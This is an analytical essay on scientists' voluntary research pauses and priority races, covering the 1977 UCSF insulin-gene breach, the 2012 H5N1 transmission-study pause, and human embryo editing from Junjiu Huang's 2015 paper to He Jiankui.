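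Scientists also had other ways to be first while gene splicing was on hold, so the pause did not leave ambitious people idle. The economist Scott Stern recounts in *Incentives and Focus in University and Industrial Research* (1995) that during the pause, Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard and Frederick Sanger's at Cambridge worked out fast methods of reading DNA, for which Gilbert and Sanger shared a Nobel Prize in 1980. Har Gobind Khorana's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built an artificial gene.

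Charles Thomas of Harvard Medical School, who sat on the NIH committee that developed the guidelines, called the hazards "imaginary" but still followed the rules. In 1977 an environmental group discovered that NIH had no formal agreement on file for his experiments, and the press and a Senate committee took up the case. NIH put his recombinant DNA grants on hold for five months. Investigators from NIH and Harvard concluded that his laboratory had complied with the guidelines all along, and none of the researchers they interviewed said otherwise.

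By then the restraint was no longer purely voluntary, since laboratories that broke the rules could lose their grants. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served on the NIH committee, estimates in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that Asilomar and the committee together set the field back by two or three years at most. He argues that nobody could have known in 1975 that the research posed no unique danger.

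### The insulin gene, January to June 1977

Scientists clone a gene by isolating it and growing copies of it in bacteria. A small ring of DNA, called a plasmid, carries the gene into the bacteria. NIH's guidelines allowed only carriers that its director had certified as safe, and at the start of 1977 he had certified two carriers for work with mammalian DNA. William Rutter and Howard Goodman, who ran two collaborating laboratories at UCSF, wanted a better one that Boyer's laboratory had designed. Rutter later testified that they had held up their research while waiting for NIH to allow a more advanced carrier.

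NIH's advisory committee met on 15–17 January and approved the new carrier provisionally, pending more data. Boyer called a colleague in San Francisco from Miami with the news, and the colleague called Axel Ullrich, a German postdoctoral researcher who had been in the United States for six months. Ullrich told Rutter that he meant to go ahead, and Rutter agreed without checking. By the end of February, Ullrich thought he had the rat insulin gene.

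On 1 March William Gartland, who ran NIH's recombinant DNA office, told Goodman at a conference in Utah that the carrier was not certified. The next day Ullrich confirmed that he had the gene. Later that month Rutter spoke by phone with DeWitt Stetten, NIH's deputy director for science, and on 19 March, by the team's account, Ullrich destroyed the bacteria. On 18 April NIH certified a different carrier, which Cook-Deegan calls technically inferior and less safe. Ullrich used it to clone the gene again, and on 9 May Rutter sent a paper to *Science*.

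Rutter and Goodman announced the first cloning of a mammalian gene at a press conference on 23 May. They did not mention the breach, and the reporters did not know about it. *Science* published the paper in June.

Cook-Deegan attributes the original error to a misunderstanding of the difference between approval and certification. Peter Seeburg, another UCSF postdoctoral researcher, made the same mistake with the gene for rat growth hormone. The race still contributed to the error. Universities commonly relayed such decisions by telephone because competition was so intense and NIH's office was, by its own admission, "desperately understaffed". The advisory committee met four times a year, while the laboratories competed from day to day. Nobody was in physical danger. New data in May showed that the carrier was among the safest available, and NIH certified it on 7 July.

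### The exposure in *Science* and the Senate hearing

The university's biosafety committee learned of the breach from rumours that began with a technician in Rutter's laboratory. Its chairman spoke to Rutter and Goodman and reported the matter at a meeting on 3 June, but in so little detail that the committee did not realise anyone had broken the rules. Gartland apparently heard about it on 9 September, when Nicholas Wade, a reporter for *Science*, telephoned with questions. Wade's article appeared on 30 September in *Science*, which had published the insulin paper three months earlier. *Insulin Gene Researchers Admit Breach of Rules* (1977) ran in the next day's issue of the magazine *Science News*.

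The hearing took place on 8 November before a Senate subcommittee chaired by Adlai Stevenson III. In his diary, Fredrickson called it the most hostile and embarrassing he had yet faced. Stevenson wanted to know why NIH had been so slow to find out and why the university had taken months to tell its own committee. NIH had been slow because Gartland had a staff of one and usually kept no record of telephone calls, and because Stetten had forgotten until October that Rutter had called him. Fredrickson had by then spent much of two years defending the guidelines against bills that would have put laboratories under much stricter federal control. "Is all of this going to be for nothing because of one uncertified plasmid?" he wrote.

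Rutter and Boyer then had to recount step by step what they had done. Stevenson told them that if regulation came, they would have brought it on all their colleagues. Rutter felt that the subcommittee had treated him badly and wrote to Stevenson about it. Fredrickson decided that NIH would need either a mild federal law within six months or an end to the experiment in self-regulation. His diary entry concludes, "It's vain to place all hope in the behavior of scientists."

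Yet Fredrickson also helped the university avoid harsher treatment. Later that month, a committee of the National Academy of Sciences came close to demanding that NIH hold a full inquiry into the San Francisco group. Fredrickson urged its members not to, because senators who wanted strict laws could have used the demand to hold a public inquisition. He preferred to tighten the guidelines. His reasoning makes sense, but it shows a weakness in leaving punishment to peers. Scientists who fear regulation have a reason to deal with a breach quietly, because public punishment may bring new rules for everyone.

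Because of the same fear, the team's silence in the spring had a wider effect. Congress was considering bills on recombinant DNA in March 1977, and Cook-Deegan thinks news of the breach might have led to stricter, less flexible legislation. He adds that promptly disclosing an innocent mistake might equally have shown that the system worked. He does not claim that the researchers kept quiet to protect their field.

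### What the researchers knew and what they kept

In 1990 the University of California sued the drug company Eli Lilly, claiming that the company's manufacture of human insulin infringed two university patents, one of them based on the 1977 work. Lilly argued in part that the university had hidden its use of the uncertified carrier. The trial judge accepted this argument in December 1995, in findings that Cook-Deegan reprints.

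Both sides in the lawsuit agreed that the breach began by accident, but they disagreed about what happened once the researchers knew the carrier was not certified. The judge found that Ullrich and others had learned at a laboratory meeting on 4 February that NIH had not certified it. That was more than three weeks before Goodman's conversation in Utah, when the team's account says they found out. UCSF's biosafety committee had told NIH in January 1978 that the researchers made no new clones after the February meeting but went on growing and examining the ones they had. The committee could offer "no satisfactory explanation". Ullrich's confirmation of the gene on 2 March therefore came from work that he and his colleagues continued after learning the carrier's status, and by then the breach was no longer inadvertent.

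The judge also found that on 19 March Ullrich destroyed the bacteria but kept the purified DNA. Rutter and Goodman had said so in registered letters they sent each other on 22 and 25 March. They wrote that the experiments had already been done and that any hypothetical danger did not lie in the DNA itself. At the trial, both men testified that they had changed their minds and destroyed the DNA as well. The judge did not believe them, because neither had corrected the letters.

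The argument in the letters was reasonable on safety grounds, because the worry was that altered bacteria might escape and multiply. But the guidelines also affected competition. While other laboratories waited for a certified carrier, a team that kept the DNA stayed ahead.

The most serious finding concerned the published paper. Rutter's manuscript described four pieces of insulin DNA as coming from the carrier certified in April. Gilbert, testifying as an expert, compared them with Ullrich's notebook and Goodman's files and concluded all four came from the uncertified carrier. He said a repeat experiment might have reproduced one of the pieces exactly, but not the other three. Gilbert was hardly neutral, since he had led the rival Harvard group, but he relied on the university's own documents. Ullrich and one of the university's experts also agreed that an exact repeat of the fourth piece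 was highly unlikely.

The dates are consistent with either version. The first attempt took about six weeks, from mid-January to 2 March. If the team really started again after 18 April, it finished the work and submitted a paper in three weeks. It could have worked that fast because it had practice or because it already had data.

The judge found that money also mattered. Rutter had told the Senate that commercial interest played no part in the use of the uncertified carrier, and the judge concluded that he "was not candid". Goodman had contacted Lilly on 9 March, and on 12 March he discussed money and shares with Genentech, the biotechnology company that Boyer had helped to found. His notes of a call to Genentech on 15 March read in part, "Lay low. Not approved. Can't apply for patent yet." These notes are hard to reconcile with the idea that the team was only sorting out a paperwork error,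 but they are better evidence of the researchers' motives in March than of why Ullrich began in January.

The judge ruled that the deception made the patent based on the 1977 work unenforceable. On appeal, Judge Lourie (1997), in *The Regents of the University of California v. Eli Lilly and Company*, reversed that part of the decision. He accepted that the uncertified carrier "appears to have been used", but the method worked with either carrier, so a patent examiner would have reached the same decision if the application had named the right one. The appeals court therefore cleared the university of misconduct in obtaining the patent, without endorsing its account of the experiment.

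### The slower rivals at Harvard

Within days of Wade's article, The Harvard Crimson reported that scientists were questioning how quickly the San Francisco group had worked, given the strict guidelines, and that a Harvard group was taking "considerably longer" over similar experiments. This is not enough to conclude that Harvard lost because it followed the rules and San Francisco didn't.

The comparison can't support that much. Harvard faced restrictions too, since the city of Cambridge had imposed its own moratorium on recombinant DNA research and lifted it only in early 1977. The rivals may also have had somewhat different goals. Stern objects that accounts of an insulin "race" treat every group as if it wanted only the commercial rewards. In his view, a university laboratory has to divide its effort between training young scientists, answering its discipline's questions and producing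 something the university can own, while a new company depends on one or two products. Gilbert told him that insulin was just one application of his laboratory's broader work on reading genes and making proteins in bacteria. Rutter described it as part of a larger study of how the pancreas develops.

Stern's objection is a useful correction, especially to the idea that Harvard was running as fast as it could. But he interviewed Gilbert and Rutter in 1993, some 16 years later, when it was more dignified to remember a broad scientific purpose than a race. Rutter had also told the writer Stephen Hall that his programme had turned "almost solely" to isolating genes once cloning became possible. Stern admits that his study, which is organised around heads of laboratories, gives too little weight to postdoctoral researchers. The head of a large laboratory can see insulin as one project among several,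 but it may be nearly everything to a newcomer such as Ullrich, who needs a result to build a career.

UCSF and Harvard competed to clone the insulin gene, but their long-term plans were less alike. Genentech, which synthesized its human insulin gene, was the first to make and patent human insulin, and it licensed the product to Lilly.

### What the breach cost and what it gained

The team kept its priority, and 20 years later Cook-Deegan still credited it with cloning the first mammalian gene. The investigations by NIH and the university ended with "no further action". The researchers faced some months of bad publicity, a hostile hearing and, much later, a trial in which a judge disbelieved the sworn testimony of two of them. Thomas, who had broken no rule, seems to have fared worse in 1977, since his grants stopped while the investigators worked. If a team in a close race could expect those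 consequences, breaking the rules could easily have been worth it.

The gain in time is harder to estimate. If the team had waited for the April carrier and needed the same six weeks, it would have had the gene around the beginning of June, about three months after Ullrich first had it and three weeks after Rutter sent the paper to *Science*. If it had insisted on Boyer's carrier, it would have had to wait until late August. Harvard was still working in October, so the San Francisco group might well have won either way. But it didn't know how far behind its rivals were, and other laboratories, including one at the City of Hope medical centre in California, were also competing. The trial judge thought it impossible to say whether the university would have been first to apply for a patent if it had followed the rules. The appeal court called the suggestion that it might not have been first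 "unfounded speculation".

Even repeating the whole experiment would not have removed all of the researchers' advantage. By April they knew that the gene could be cloned and roughly what to look for, and destroying the bacteria could not erase that knowledge. Only delaying publication or withholding credit could have cancelled the head start.

The patent brought the university less than it had hoped. The appeals court upheld the trial judge's ruling that the claims asserted against Lilly were invalid, because the university had described only the rat insulin gene but claimed insulin genes from other animals, including humans. A second patent, on the human gene, did not cover Lilly's method. To obtain that patent, the university had narrowed its claims after an examiner cited its team's own 1977 paper and a 1978 paper from Gilbert's group. The breach played no part in either ruling.

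A breach three years later had far more serious consequences. In July 1980 Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, used recombinant DNA to treat two patients with a blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy. He had told them and his collaborators that he would not use it. His university's review board had been considering his proposal for more than a year and rejected it the day after the last treatment. Cline had resisted an outside review because he wanted to keep his ideas from competitors. Cook-Deegan concludes that "scientific priority and fame are powerfully seductive", but leaves open whether they were Cline's main motive.

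Rumours reached NIH within months, and the *Los Angeles Times* broke the story in October. Cline resigned as head of his department and lost several grants. For three years he had to attach the investigators' report to new NIH grant applications. His harsher treatment doesn't show that NIH had become stricter about laboratory rules, because he had also put patients at risk and lied to them. He gained no credit for being first. Cook-Deegan wrote in 1997 that nearly all molecular biologists would recognise Cline's name because of his censure.

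## Rival bird flu laboratories and the 2012 pause

When influenza researchers agreed to a pause in January 2012, two rival laboratories had already finished the experiments that caused the alarm and sent their papers to journals. The biologists who paused gene-splicing work in 1974 did so before carrying out most of the experiments that worried them.

H5N1 is a strain of bird flu that rarely infects people. New Hampshire Public Radio (2012) reported that about 600 people had caught it and more than half of them had died. Flu researchers wanted to know whether it could ever spread easily from person to person. Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison each found that an altered form of the virus could spread between ferrets, which researchers often use as a stand-in for people.

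### The request to withhold details

Kawaoka submitted his paper to *Nature* in August 2011. Fouchier described his results at a conference in Malta in September, and sent his paper to *Science*. Members of the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government on research that others could misuse, began receiving both manuscripts on 12 October. Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*, a *Nature* feature from May 2012, describes the board's work. After five and a half weeks and hundreds of emails, the board recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but share the methods and data only with approved scientists and health officials. This was the first time it had recommended such a restriction since it began meeting in 2005.

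The government passed the request on to the researchers and editors, and announced it on 20 December. In a statement printed in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), it called the recommendations "non-binding". American law would even have allowed the researchers to post their papers online. But Sandman (2012), in *Science versus Spin*, judged that the career consequences would be "to say the least, daunting" for anyone who published a paper after the government had persuaded a major journal to drop it. Both journals held the papers back.

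Under the board's plan, both teams would have kept their priority, because the main finding would still have appeared under each team's name. The plan failed for practical reasons. In February 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) held a closed meeting in Geneva, mostly of flu researchers. The participants preferred full publication and saw no workable way to share the details with selected people only. The board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised manuscripts. Francis Collins, the director of NIH, told members that export rules and other countries' freedom-of-information laws made it impossible to set up selective sharing quickly. The board therefore had to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing. It voted to recommend publishing both papers, unanimously for Kawaoka's and 12–6 for Fouchier's.

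Michael Osterholm, a public-health researcher on the board, complained afterwards that the presentations had been one-sided. NIH had funded both sets of experiments and also funded some board members' own research. Another member, Michael Imperiale, admitted that he had thought about the risk of offending a funder, but said he had voted according to his conscience.

*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 3 May, according to the University of Wisconsin's announcement, *After epic debate, avian flu research sees light of day* (Devitt, 2012). Fouchier's took longer, partly because Dutch export controls prevented him from submitting his revised paper. In April, Scudellari's *H5N1 Researcher to Defy Dutch Gov't?* reported that Fouchier was prepared to publish without the government's permission. *Science* published his paper on 21 June, seven weeks after Kawaoka's.

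### Sixty days that became a year

On 20 January 2012, while both papers were on hold, *Science* and *Nature* published a letter in which 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, promised "a voluntary pause of 60 days" (Bio-IT World, *Flu Researchers Voluntarily Pause*, 2012). They said they wanted to allow time for international discussion. According to Epstein's *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (2025), the pause covered research that would make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals and experiments with live viruses that already spread between ferrets. Other H5N1 research continued.

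The 60-day pause was due to end on 20 March. Before then, participants at the Geneva meeting recommended extending it until the relevant authorities had settled the safety and security conditions for further work. The researchers agreed, so the pause no longer had a fixed end date, and its length depended on several governments.

By October, both papers were in print and the pause was still in force. In *The Pause on Avian H5N1 Influenza Virus Transmission Research Should Be Ended*, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka (2012) argued that it was unreasonable to wait for every country to make a final decision. The journal *mBio* published their commentary with others, which Medical Xpress' *Research on enhanced transmissibility in H5N1 influenza* (2012) summarises. Anthony Fauci, whose NIH institute funded much of the field, thought the benefits outweighed the risks, but said that scientists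 had not yet done enough to involve the public. Marc Lipsitch and Barry Bloom of Harvard wanted stricter safety rules and a thorough public discussion first.

The researchers ended the pause themselves on 23 January 2013, a year and three days after it began. In *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu*, a letter to both journals, Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues (2013) declared that the aims of the pause "have been met in some countries and are close to being met in others". The 40 signatories told colleagues not to restart work in countries that had not yet decided on their conditions, which then included the United States, or US-funded work anywhere else. Some later accounts, such as *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*, put the length of the pause at a little over eight months. The three researchers called for an end to the pause at about that point, but it lasted another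 three months.

Fouchier told reporters that the group had not waited for the American government because nobody knew how long it would take, according to *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013), published by the news service of CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota centre that Osterholm directs. The people who decided that the pause had served its purpose were largely those who wanted to resume the work. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, called the decision "premature and irresponsible" because nobody independent had weighed the risks against the benefits. A *Nature* editorial also regretted the lack of an independent assessment.

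### Why the pause held

No breach of the pause seems to have become public. When the pause ended, Ebright and Osterholm complained about the missing risk assessment and the danger of sharing the results too widely. They would have had good reason to mention any cheating they knew of, but a laboratory could have started a forbidden experiment without outsiders noticing, so their silence is only weak evidence that everyone complied.

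The timing of the pause removed much of the temptation to break it. By January 2012 both teams had submitted their main results, so neither could win or lose priority for those results by running another experiment. Breaking the pause could earn a team credit only for follow-up work. That credit had some value, since Fouchier was eager to refine his findings, and Osterholm wrote after the March meeting that Fouchier had told the board about a further result. But follow-up work usually earns less credit, which would probably not have made up for the scandal of breaking the pause.

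The researchers also had some say in what they gave up. In January, NIH disclosed that members of the advisory board had discussed a temporary pause on communicating this kind of research widely. The researchers offered to stop experiments instead. Stopping experiments delayed later work but, unlike a pause on communication, did not delay credit for the two finished papers.

Few laboratories did this kind of work, which by the reasoning in the waiting example made the pause easier to keep. It also helped that both leaders, who had the most to gain from breaking the pause, had publicly signed on to it. Either could still have cheated in private, but he could not have published the result without revealing that he had broken his word.

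The promise of an end after 60 days probably made the letter easier to sign, but it can't explain why the researchers kept to the pause for another ten months. During that time, they had to consider the WHO's recommendation and the prospect of stricter rules if they ignored it. They also depended on government money, and on the day the pause began, NIH announced that it and the other American agencies that conducted or funded such research would observe the pause too. Science News' *Designer Flu* also mentions threats of imprisonment among the researchers' troubles in this period.

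Funding affected how soon each laboratory could resume work after the pause. Fouchier planned to restart within weeks the part of his work that NIH did not fund, while Kawaoka had to wait for the American agencies to finish their rules. NIH issued a framework for funding decisions on 21 February 2013. The laboratories had kept to the pause under unusually favourable conditions, since breaking it would have earned them little credit and put a great deal of funding at risk. Their restraint is therefore poor evidence that they would have waited if neither had yet obtained the main result.

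### Whether priority drove the work

Colleagues saw the two men as rivals. Enserink's January 2012 profile, *Two rivals, two strategies*, quotes the virologist Andrew Pekosz, who called them competitors "in a healthy way" and noted that they often spoke in the same sessions at meetings. Fouchier had almost a dozen papers and reviews in *Science* and a few in *Nature*, while Kawaoka had the opposite record. Derek Smith, a friend and co-author of Fouchier's, said it was "no accident" that both had made major findings on the same question. None of these colleagues described either man as hurrying or skipping a precaution to beat the other, but they had little reason to criticise two leaders of their own field to a reporter.

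Both projects would probably have gone ahead without any rivalry, because NIH had asked for this research. An expert panel that it convened in 2006 gave priority to studying how bird flu might start to spread between people, and NIH soon commissioned projects from both laboratories. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* adds that the work fitted the WHO's research agenda, and that NIH's spending on influenza research rose from $196 million in 2006 to $261 million in 2007. The two teams made the same discovery at about the same time partly because NIH was paying both to look for it.

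The wish for credit more clearly influenced how the two men handled their results. Kawaoka avoided reporters. Daryl Buss, the dean of his veterinary school, explained that Kawaoka did not want to put his *Nature* paper at risk, but conceded that Kawaoka could have discussed the background or the policy questions without doing so. Fouchier welcomed reporters to his laboratory and appeared on the front page of the *New York Times*. In November 2011 he described his virus as "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". From February 2012, when he was trying to get his paper published in full, he described the virus in much less alarming terms. Sandman, who traced the change, thinks that Fouchier first wanted to arouse interest and later to calm fears, but acknowledges that this is an inference. A scientist who wanted attention might have behaved this way, but so might one who thought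 that governments were neglecting a real threat.

Both men said they were trying to prevent a pandemic. On 25 January 2012, five days after publishing the letter that announced the pause, *Nature* published a comment in which Kawaoka called for transmission studies "with urgency", as The Scientist's *H5N1 Researcher Speaks Out* reported. He argued, in a passage reprinted in Truthdig's *Scientist*, that the viruses circulating in nature already posed a threat because influenza mutates constantly. In October, he, Fouchier and García-Sastre wrote that the research would help health officials watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses and choose vaccine candidates. Fouchier also expected it to help countries eradicate the virus and test which drugs and vaccines worked best. Participants at the Geneva meeting agreed that the findings were useful for public health surveillance.

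The public health argument for restarting is hard to separate from the wish to be first, because either motive would make a researcher want to restart quickly. The way the pause ended is weak evidence that Kawaoka did not care mainly about beating Fouchier. He signed a letter that allowed Fouchier to resume some work while Kawaoka's own had to wait, when he could have insisted that everyone restart together. However, he may have expected a short wait, since Fauci was predicting American rules within several weeks.

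Fouchier's readiness to defy the Dutch export controls is the strongest sign that the wish to publish could outweigh a rule. He may have wanted the credit, or he may have objected to governments deciding what scientists can publish. The prospect of credit could also have affected both men's judgement even if their public health arguments were sincere. The *Nature* feature on the advisory board suggested that it may be too much to expect scientists to weigh the risks of their own work coolly against what they gain from publishing it. On this evidence, priority probably affected when and where the two men published, and how they spoke about their work, more than which experiments they chose to do.

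U.S. funding rules have since replaced much of the researchers' voluntary restraint. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which the White House approved in July, bars federal agencies from funding "dangerous gain-of-function research". This category includes making germs more harmful or transmissible where the consequences for society could be severe. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) lists penalties that include up to five years of ineligibility for funding. As of early October 2026, the policy was due to take effect in mid-November, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, and it did not yet cover privately funded research.

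## Editing human embryos, from the 2015 papers to the first babies

In 2015, scientists asked their colleagues to hold back from editing human embryos. The teams doing the editing had signed no such letter, unlike the two leading bird flu researchers, who had both signed the one that began their pause. The requests followed the arrival of CRISPR, a cheap and simple tool for cutting DNA at a chosen point, which researchers adapted from bacteria around 2012. If an edited embryo grows into a person, that person's children can inherit the change.

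### What scientists asked for in March 2015

Lanphier, Urnov and colleagues proposed "a voluntary moratorium in the scientific community" on modifying the DNA of human reproductive cells in *Don't edit the human germ line*, a commentary *Nature* posted on 12 March 2015. Edward Lanphier told *Nature*'s reporters that he wanted "a halt on anything that approaches germline editing" in human embryos, including research (*DNA Editing of Human Embryos Alarms Scientists*, Scientific American's reprint of the *Nature* article).

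Lanphier and his colleagues argued that nobody could be sure how editing had affected a child until after birth, and perhaps not for years. They also feared that a public outcry would hold back treatments that edit ordinary body cells, whose changes patients don't pass on to their children. All five worked on such treatments, and Lanphier ran a company developing them. A moratorium on editing embryos would have done little to restrict their own work, though that doesn't make their argument wrong.

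A week later *Science* published a different request. In *A Prudent Path Forward*, Baltimore, Berg and colleagues (2015) asked scientists to "strongly discourage" any attempt to create a baby from an edited embryo while scientific and governmental organisations discussed the implications. But they encouraged laboratory research on the method, including in human cells, because the discussion would need evidence about safety. The 18 authors included Jennifer Doudna, who helped develop CRISPR, and Paul Berg, who had chaired the committee behind the 1974 pause on gene splicing. The International Society for Stem Cell Research made a similar request the same day, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *A Tipping Point on Human Germline Modification*.

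Whether editing a discarded embryo in a laboratory dish broke the pause therefore depended on which group's statement a scientist accepted. Unlike Berg's 1974 committee, none of the groups named a specific event that would end the pause.

The *Science* article came out of a meeting in Napa, California, whose participants all worked in the United States. Much of the embryo work was happening in China, and the researchers there, whose cooperation mattered most, had not agreed to anything. Xingxu Huang of ShanghaiTech University, who had helped produce gene-edited monkeys, was already asking his ethics committee for permission to edit discarded human embryos. Several researchers also told *Nature* that journals were considering papers on edited human embryos.

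### The paper that *Nature* and *Science* turned down

One of those papers came from Junjiu Huang, a biologist at Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou who is not related to Xingxu Huang. He told MIT Technology Review, in *Years before CRISPR babies, this man was the first* (2018), that he began about three months after the monkey report of January 2014 and needed about half a year. He had therefore probably finished the experiments before anyone published a call to stop.

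In *CRISPR/Cas9-mediated gene editing in human tripronuclear zygotes* (2015), Liang, Xu and colleagues from Huang's laboratory tried to repair a gene that causes an inherited blood disease. They used embryos that fertility clinics discard because an extra set of chromosomes prevents them from developing into babies. Of 54 embryos tested, four carried the intended repair, and the team also found unintended changes elsewhere in the DNA. They concluded that medical use might be premature.

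Huang said that *Nature* and *Science* rejected the paper partly on ethical grounds. Both journals declined to comment, according to Scientific American's *Chinese Scientists Genetically Modify Human Embryos*, another reprint from *Nature*'s news pages. Ma (2016), in a Chinese commentary on the controversy, wrote that the journals denied Huang's account. MIT Technology Review reported that reviewers also called the work sloppy. The journals may have had both reasons, and outsiders can't tell which was decisive without the reviewers' reports. On the Practical Ethics blog, the Oxford Uehiro Centre called a refusal on ethical grounds remarkable, because the embryos could not have become children and the study measured the risks people were worried about.

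Huang's team then submitted the paper to *Protein & Cell*, a journal that Springer publishes with an affiliate of China's education ministry. The journal received the paper on 30 March, accepted it on 1 April and published it on 18 April. Critics charged that nobody could have reviewed it properly in two days. The editor-in-chief, Zihe Rao, replied that the journal had arranged scientific review, consulted experts on ethics and publishing, and asked for revisions. He said the journal normally took up to two weeks but moved faster for significant work. A Springer representative added that Huang had supplied the reviews from *Nature* and *Science* and had already revised the paper in response, as Gizmodo's *Journal Defends Its Publication Of Controversial Human Embryo Study* reports.

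Springer's explanation makes the speed more believable, since revising a paper to answer old reviews can save weeks. The published version cites both March commentaries, so the authors changed it late. However, the editors were relying partly on reviewers whose advice had led two other journals to reject the paper, and outsiders can't check how well the revisions answered the objections.

In *Urgency to rein in the gene-editing technology*, Zhang (2015), the managing editor of *Protein & Cell*, defended the journal's decision to publish the paper by Huang's team. Zhang wrote that publication was not an endorsement but "the sounding of an alarm", and asked the field to avoid risky studies voluntarily until it had agreed on new rules. Gizmodo's reporter found this suspicious, since scientists already knew that the method wasn't ready for making babies. The request was also convenient for Huang's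 team, because the first paper was already in print and the call for restraint applied to later researchers.

Huang had a reason to hurry, because at least four groups in China were working on editing human embryos, according to a source who spoke to *Nature*'s reporters. He would probably still have been first after a normal two-week review, since the next embryo-editing paper did not appear until 2016, but he couldn't have known that. The wish to be first is only one possible explanation for his speed. He had also been trying to publish for months and said he wanted people to see real data.

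It is hard to call the paper a breach of the recommendations made in March, though Bioethics Today's *Treading the Line Between Sensational and Groundbreaking Science* says it "seemed to fly in the face of" them. Lanphier and his colleagues had asked scientists not to edit embryos, but Huang had already done so, and they had not asked anyone to withhold finished work. The *Science* proposal encouraged experiments like Huang's, at least if the team had reported the work openly.

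### What being first brought Huang

In December 2015, *Nature*'s journalists named Huang among ten people who had mattered in science that year. The list measures attention and is not a prize. Three years later the journalists chose He Jiankui, who had announced the first gene-edited babies, while noting that few people would argue his approach had helped, according to Sixth Tone (2018). *Nature*'s editors had rejected Huang's paper, but its news staff, who work independently of the editors who choose research papers, helped to make him famous. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Stopping or Selling Human Germline Modification* notes that many people first heard of the paper from *Nature*'s news report.

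Cheng (2016) also praised Huang, more plainly, in *The rising young scientist stars in China*, published in *Protein & Cell*. Cheng called the work a great breakthrough and said that Huang had published it "determinedly" despite unfair treatment by "vindictive peer scientists". Cheng lists several awards but doesn't say that any of them was for the embryo paper.

MIT Technology Review reports that, despite his gains, a prominent Harvard biologist suggested Huang might have "deranged motivations", and nobody invited him to the Washington summit that his paper had helped to bring about. He declined to be interviewed even for his profile in *Nature*'s list (Cyranoski 2015, *365 days*). When he finally talked to a reporter in 2018, he said he would do the experiment again.

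### Does refusing a paper deter anyone?

That summit, in December 2015, settled the previous spring's disagreement in favour of laboratory research. Its organisers said that making a gene-edited baby would be irresponsible until scientists had dealt with the safety problems and there was "broad societal consensus". The scientific academies of the United States, the United Kingdom and China supported the statement. MIT Technology Review noted in 2018 that no group of gene-editing experts had organised another call to stop the laboratory work.

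Journals' handling of embryo editing changed with the consensus. In 2016 another Chinese team reported an attempt to alter a gene called CCR5 in non-viable embryos. The paper appeared in a specialist journal, the *Journal of Assisted Reproduction and Genetics*, and caused much less uproar. Members of the team describe the work in *Human germline editing*. In August 2017 *Nature* published an American-led team's correction of a mutation that causes heart disease. One British scientist called it "cutting-edge science" in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to genome editing a disease-causing mutation in human embryos*. *Query the merits of embryo editing for reproductive research now* (Hyun and Osborn, 2017) points out that this team, unlike Huang, had used viable embryos. A month later, *Highly efficient base editing in human tripronuclear zygotes* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reported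 work on non-viable embryos and appeared in *Protein & Cell*, as Huang's paper had.

*Nature* rejected Huang's paper, which used embryos that could not become babies, but two years later accepted an American team's work on viable embryos. By then, scientists had agreed that such research was acceptable, and the American team reported much better results than Huang's. Some Chinese scientists suspected a double standard. The record fits all three explanations, and Huang's critics never had to say publicly what a Chinese team would have needed to do to satisfy them.

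These refusals can be read as sanctions. Huang lost a paper in *Nature* or *Science*, along with the extra citations and, at many Chinese universities, most of the cash bonus that such a paper brings. A scientist who expects such a loss might choose a different experiment.

The other reading is that refusing a paper only sends it to another journal, and Huang's case mostly supports this. Reviewers first saw the manuscript in late 2014, and it was published the following April with its claim to be first intact. It then received more attention than most papers in *Nature* do. As long as one respectable journal will publish a result, a refusal elsewhere reduces its prestige without affecting priority.

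Huang's case is a weak test of whether refusing papers promotes restraint, though, because *Nature* and *Science* were not enforcing a rule the field had agreed on. Such work also became respectable within two years, so researchers might reasonably have concluded that objections to the first experiment of its kind fade quickly. The papers on the first gene-edited babies were a better test, because editors and scientists agreed much more widely that nobody should start a pregnancy with an edited embryo.

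### He Jiankui's bid for a first

He Jiankui trained as a physicist in China, took a doctorate at Rice University and worked at Stanford before moving to the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen. In January 2017 he spoke at a small workshop in Berkeley that Doudna had helped to organise, and said that creating gene-edited people before solving the safety problems would be "extremely irresponsible behavior". Five weeks later he asked a Shenzhen hospital's ethics committee for permission to do so. Cohen's *The untold story of the ‘circle of trust’*, published in *Science*, reconstructs these events from emails, documents and interviews.

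He Jiankui's project aimed to create children resistant to HIV by disabling the CCR5 gene. The fathers had HIV and the mothers did not. A routine fertility procedure could already keep the virus from reaching the embryo, so the children didn't need editing to be born healthy. At a summit in Hong Kong in 2018, the Harvard biologist David Liu asked him what unmet medical need the project had addressed.

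He Jiankui's application to the ethics committee is the best evidence of what he hoped to gain. In the translation in *He Jiankui's Genetic Misadventure* (Nie 2018), he promised that the project would "stand out in the increasingly intense international competition of gene editing technologies" and ranked it above in vitro fertilisation, which had won a Nobel Prize. MIT Technology Review reports that he believed he could win one himself. People tend to exaggerate when they ask for permission, so the wording may overstate how much the race mattered to him, but he evidently expected a hospital committee to find it persuasive.

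No other team is known to have been trying for a birth at the time, but there was a general expectation that somebody would, which may have been enough to hurry He Jiankui. By March 2017, teams in China had already achieved the easier firsts, reporting the first edited human embryos and the first attempt to alter CCR5 in them. The first birth, which scientists had agreed to avoid, was the most valuable first left, and a newcomer with little published work in the field could gain much more from it than from another laboratory paper.

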